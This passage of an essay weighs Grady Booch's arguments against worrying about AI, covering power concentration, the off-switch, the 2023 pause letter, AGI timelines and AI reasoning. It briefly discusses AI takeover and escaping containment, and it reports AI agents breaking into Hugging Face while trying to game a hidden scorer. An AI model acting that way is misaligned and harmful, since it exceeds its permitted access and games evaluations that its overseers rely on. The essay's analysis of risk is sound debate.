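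Suppose a billionaire uses an AI to run his companies, and it does so well that he gives it control of his bank accounts, data centres and staff. If the AI has goals of its own, it has gained a lot of power without fighting anyone for it, but if it is perfectly obedient, the billionaire has gained that power instead. Solving alignment in the narrow sense of obedience would remove the danger of an AI gaining power this way, but increase the danger of a person doing so.

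Booch says of AI systems that "we can always unplug them", but the danger he sees from billionaires weakens that reassurance. The "we" sounds like humanity, though the off switch belongs to whoever owns the machine. A billionaire whose power depends on an AI would have strong reason to keep it running, and could hire guards to stop others from shutting it down.

### Why Booch signed the pause letter

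In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause for six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Booch signed it. Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that Musk signed it too. In the TED talk, Booch had named Musk among the brilliant minds who were "fundamentally wrong" about superintelligence.

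The letter covered much of what Booch had called a distraction. It asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in Boing Boing's *Tech leaders scientists etc call for pause in AI development*, 2023). It also asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions.

Booch gave his reasons to the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, for an article about members who had signed. He objected that companies were releasing these models without being open about their training data, their design, their guardrails or what happened to users' data. He didn't say that the next model might take over, and he could hardly have thought so, since he and Marcus agreed that large language models were nowhere near AGI.

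Many other signatories had reservations about the letter. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, and heard back from 37. Most respondents didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about, and almost none had much hope of a pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and self-selected, but it shows that signing the letter didn't necessarily mean agreeing with Musk.

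Signing the 2023 call for a six-month pause fits well with Booch's later worry about metacorporations, but less well with his 2016 talk. In the talk, he trusted the people who train machines to pass on good values, and was sure that everyone would see a dangerous system coming. By 2023 he was asking the people training these systems to stop for six months because they wouldn't say what they were building.

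## How far away is AGI, and who should be believed?

Booch's third reason for not worrying is that human-level AI is generations away. He argued this most fully in a conversation with Marcus, which Marcus published in early 2023 under the title "AGI will not happen in your lifetime". The exchange began with a tweet about AGI that even Marcus thought went too far. Both men thought that a computer could in principle have a mind, but that large language models were nowhere near having one. Marcus still thought AGI could quite possibly arrive before the end of the century, and asked why Booch was so sure that nobody could build it in the next 75 years. Booch thought it would take "more like a few generations".

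Booch and Marcus disagreed less than they seemed to. Booch described Marcus as expecting AGI "within a few decades", but Marcus had said 75 years. That is three generations of 25 years each, so the two could have had the same year in mind.

### Parts without a whole

Booch's main argument is about cognitive architecture, meaning a design for how memory, reasoning, planning and perception fit together in one mind. He says researchers have made remarkable progress on the parts but don't know how to join them, and that more data and chips won't solve that problem. He has studied several such designs and worked on his own, called Self, which draws partly on Marvin Minsky's idea of the mind as a society of simple agents. In his experience, everybody who builds one thinks they have found the right design, and then discovers things they didn't know they needed to know.

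Marcus agreed that "architecture is all". But AI has since improved greatly without anyone solving the problem as Booch posed it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports METR's estimates of the task length at which models fail half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. That length was about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026, more than ten doublings in about four years. Failing half the time is a low standard, and a set of test tasks doesn't capture everything a job involves. Still, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the abilities useful for AI research were still rising quickly and had become harder to measure.

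Booch could reply that AI agents are the beginnings of an architecture, since they connect a language model to tools. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that people who build multi-agent systems should read Minsky. But if that is how the full architecture gets built, companies are already spending a great deal of money on building it.

He also appeals to evolution, which he says took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to people (later in the conversation he says "several million"). He doubts that engineers can compress the remaining work into a few decades, but his own forecast compresses it into a century or so. Both are tiny next to 300 million years, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer either. Evolution also had no goal of building a mind, and it took far longer to produce a bird than engineers took to produce an aeroplane.

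Marcus replied that a field can be stuck for a long time and then move fast once somebody has the right idea, as genetics did. Biologists spent years looking for genes in proteins. Then Oswald Avery identified DNA as the genetic material in 1944, Watson and Crick had its structure by 1953, and Kary Mullis had a method for copying it by 1983. Marcus added that if AGI needs seven discoveries and researchers make one per decade, he still wins. At that rate he would lose if it needed eight, and neither man knew how many it would need.

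Marcus and Booch were also predicting the arrival of different things. Marcus meant AGI in the usual sense, while Booch preferred to speak of a spectrum that runs from intelligence through consciousness to sentience and sapience. A synthetic mind, as he uses the term, needs all of these, including some mechanism for subjective experience. Marcus asked whether he meant there would be no AGI until there was sentient AI, and Booch never fully answered.

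Booch's "few generations" may be an estimate only for a synthetic mind. Bostrom's argument requires a machine that is very good at reaching its goals, whether or not it feels anything, and such a machine might arrive long before a synthetic mind does. The difference between the two matters more than the choice of decade.

### The crane, the street and the kitchen

The two men agreed on a test. Booch said that people can teach an AI to play many video games, but that it couldn't transfer those skills to controlling a crane in a shipyard, finding its way along a New York street to shop, or cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus took this as the terms of a bet for a pizza. They set no deadline, so it isn't clear who would win.

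The test is a good measure of flexibility, because nobody can train a machine on a kitchen it has never encountered. But it is too hard to be a good test of danger, since a system with no hands could fail all three parts and still do most office work or break into a computer network.

Booch also said to watch for a machine that could play with something it didn't know how to do and keep trying until it got a reasonable result, which would mark "a momentous shift". Ou describes something close to this in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, where two Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. The result covers only one game with fixed rules, but it came early in the "next few decades" that Booch had allowed for advances in self-directed learning.

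### False dawns and false alarms

Booch calls himself a historian of computing with a "jaded and cynical view" of his field's optimism. Norbert Wiener thought analog mechanisms might produce artificial intelligence, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell relied on formal logic, and Edward Feigenbaum on encoded expert knowledge. Booch says his colleagues now think they need only enough data and graphics chips. In the TED talk, he had instead used history to argue that people who feared the car and the telephone had worried too much.

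A track record is good evidence about a new case only if it would have looked different had the answer been different. Suppose that in every decade since the 1950s somebody had forecast AGI within twenty years. Every such forecast made before 2020 would have been wrong whether AGI were going to arrive in 2040 or in 2140. The failures are a good reason not to take the next forecaster's word for it, but they aren't evidence for the later date over the earlier one.

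Booch's own account of the field gives a reason not to read too much into failure. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that researchers wrote off neural networks as a dead end because they lacked the computing power and algorithms to make them work. Every leading AI system now runs on neural networks. The early enthusiasts chose the right method but expected it to succeed too soon. Better hardware was a large part of why it eventually worked, which is hard to reconcile with Booch's insistence that hardware isn't the problem.

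His record of false alarms has a different weakness. In the same interview, he discussed the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. He said that people who now think they needn't have worried are mistaken, because it took a lot of heroic work to prevent the failures. By the same reasoning, a disaster that never came doesn't prove that the people who feared it were foolish, and some of them may have prevented it. Booch also chose cars and telephones for his list. The record would have looked less reassuring if he had chosen nuclear weapons, to which he has since compared software.

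Sceptics, like enthusiasts, can misjudge how fast AI will progress. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and his colleagues used to say there would be plenty of warning before an AI takeover. Agents might break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, for example, or AIs might solve the great open problems of mathematics, and that would be the time to panic. He now thinks those signs have appeared, and he has no patience with people who respond by choosing new ones. The signs don't prove that a takeover is coming, since he and his colleagues may have chosen the wrong ones.

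### Could a language model have discovered viruses?

By 2026 Booch had a more specific objection to language models. He said on Oxide and Friends that they can do induction and deduction but are "architecturally incapable of abductive reasoning", which he defined as producing theories from data. He said a model trained on all the scientific literature up to the mid-1800s would never discover cells and viruses, because they lie outside its training data. He gave this as a reason he was not worried about such systems.

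The example is wrong about cells. Robert Hooke described them in 1665, and by 1839 biologists had proposed that plants and animals are made of them, so the model would have read about them. Viruses are a fairer example. Biologists inferred them in the 1890s, when sap from diseased tobacco plants stayed infectious after passing through a filter too fine for bacteria. But a person shut in a library in 1850 wouldn't have discovered viruses either. To test Booch's claim, someone would have to give the tobacco results to a model trained only on text from 1890 or earlier and ask it what could explain them.

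Booch's definition also covers more ordinary thinking. If a program fails only on Mondays and an engineer guesses that a weekly backup is locking a file, she has produced a theory from data. AI coding agents make such guesses all the time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted on a bad theory about how a hidden scorer worked. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models only appear to reason abductively and in fact produce text from statistical patterns. That may be right, but it would not make the break-in any less harmful to Hugging Face.

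The harder question is whether these systems can invent a new kind of explanation, as the discoverers of viruses did. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, doubts it. He says that generative AI has mastered induction and is rapidly mastering deduction, but lacks a mechanism for what Einstein called an intuitive jump from experience to axioms. His example is general relativity, which Einstein reached with very little data to fit. This is a position paper built around one discovery, and few humans could make such a jump either. But Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, so ignorance of the technology or envy of the companies selling it can't explain his doubts.

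Mathematical results from late 2026 undercut part of Booch's argument. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is computationally intractable. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones researchers already had. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced in November that he had got Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, in 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. A general inability to produce things absent from its training data therefore can't be what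 stops a language model from discovering viruses.

Proving a conjecture is still different from forming a theory. Khot and Riemann had already stated what needed proving, and a computer can check a proof line by line. Scientists have to come up with the theory themselves. Several theories may fit the same data, and it can take years of experiments to choose between them.

AI does much worse on work closer to that kind. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the models' best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. Most ideas that human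 researchers try don't lead to a published success either, but 15% is still a poor result in the same year as the Unique Games proof. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly concludes from two case studies that agents make progress where success is easy to verify and struggle where it isn't.

Booch would attribute that to architecture. Training could also explain it. Developers can most easily reward a model on tasks that a computer can mark, so models would get good at those tasks first. If training is the cause, the weakness might fade as developers find ways to mark the rest. The evidence of 2026 fits the claim that language models have been bad at it so far. Calling them "architecturally incapable" extends the claim to every future language model, and Booch gives little argument for that beyond the example of the cells and viruses.

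### Booch against the forecasters

Booch dismisses people who forecast otherwise. He told Oxide and Friends that the singularity, the moment of runaway technological change that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects in 2045, is good mainly for clickbait and selling books. He also thinks that Musk's predictions are mistaken and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have "vastly overreached". Booch (2025) wrote more generally on Bluesky that "any sufficiently advanced AI hype is indistinguishable from grift."

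His fullest reply was to Amodei, who had said that software engineering would be automatable within 12 months. On The Pragmatic Engineer in February 2026, Booch called this "utter bullshit" and gave a motive for the forecast and reasons to think it false.

Booch said Amodei will make outrageous statements because he runs a company that needs to make money. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, made a similar point about the industry, telling Fortune (2025) that companies have made big investments "and they have to pay off". This is a fair reason not to take Amodei's word for things only he can see, such as how good his unreleased models are, but it doesn't make his forecast false. Amodei had the same motive when he predicted that AI would soon write about 90% of code. Booch had just agreed with his host that this prediction had sounded silly and then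 came true. Booch also has a stake, having spent fifty years in the profession that Amodei says machines can take over.

Booch's reasons are better. He says software engineers balance technical, economic, human, legal and ethical forces, and writing code is only one of the ways they do it. Amodei's tools automate the lowest level of the work, as compilers did when they translated programs into machine instructions. Programmers feared for their jobs then too, but ended up writing more software than ever. Booch accepts that people who build simple apps or maintain delivery pipelines will lose work.

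The compiler is a weaker precedent than Booch suggests. Each earlier tool took over one level of the work and left the level above to people. Amodei forecasts that AI will take over the levels above as well, and a history of tools that couldn't do so doesn't refute him. Booch also said that coding agents work only on things people have done "hundreds and hundreds of times before". That was doubtful in February and is untenable now, since nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before.

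Booch looks likely to be right about the forecast. If Amodei made it at Davos in January, as Booch thought, it expires in about a month. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks that Epoch's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which the best models scored 65%. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, so this is indirect evidence about software engineering. But a model that can't yet plan a research project to an employer's satisfaction probably can't decide what software a hospital needs, what it may legally do with patients' records and which features to drop when the money runs out.

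The dates for the other forecasts haven't arrived yet. Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Epoch's result suggests a lot is left to do. Kurzweil's date is almost two decades away. Booch cited the long wait for fully self-driving cars against Musk, which is a reason to doubt Musk's dates but is weak evidence about AGI.

### Comparing dates

There are better forecasts than those of company heads. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a panel polled in April and May. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers.

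| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Booch, 2023 | A synthetic mind | "A few generations", or very roughly 2075 to 2100 |
| Marcus, 2023 | Intelligence as flexible and reliable as a human's | Quite possibly before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI does every job better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Experts, 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
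| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |

Booch's date is at least a quarter of a century later than the panel's, but his milestone is much harder. The panel's machine doesn't need a body, feelings, or the ability to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The panel also assumed that its milestone would be reached this century, which makes its median dates earlier than they would otherwise be. A person could consistently accept both 2050 for the panel's office worker and a few generations for Booch's synthetic mind.

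The panel's milestone is more useful for deciding whether to worry. A machine that outperformed nine in ten lawyers, programmers and financiers would not be superintelligent, but it could already do much of what Bostrom feared. Most of the people who heard Booch speak in San Francisco could expect to be alive in 2050.

The panel may be badly wrong, in either direction. Booch may be too, since he is a computer scientist and says that computer scientists have always misjudged how long AGI will take. He also gives no probability for his date. If he were 80% sure that AGI was more than fifty years off, there would still be a one in five chance, by his own estimate, that it comes sooner, and people insure their houses against much smaller risks.
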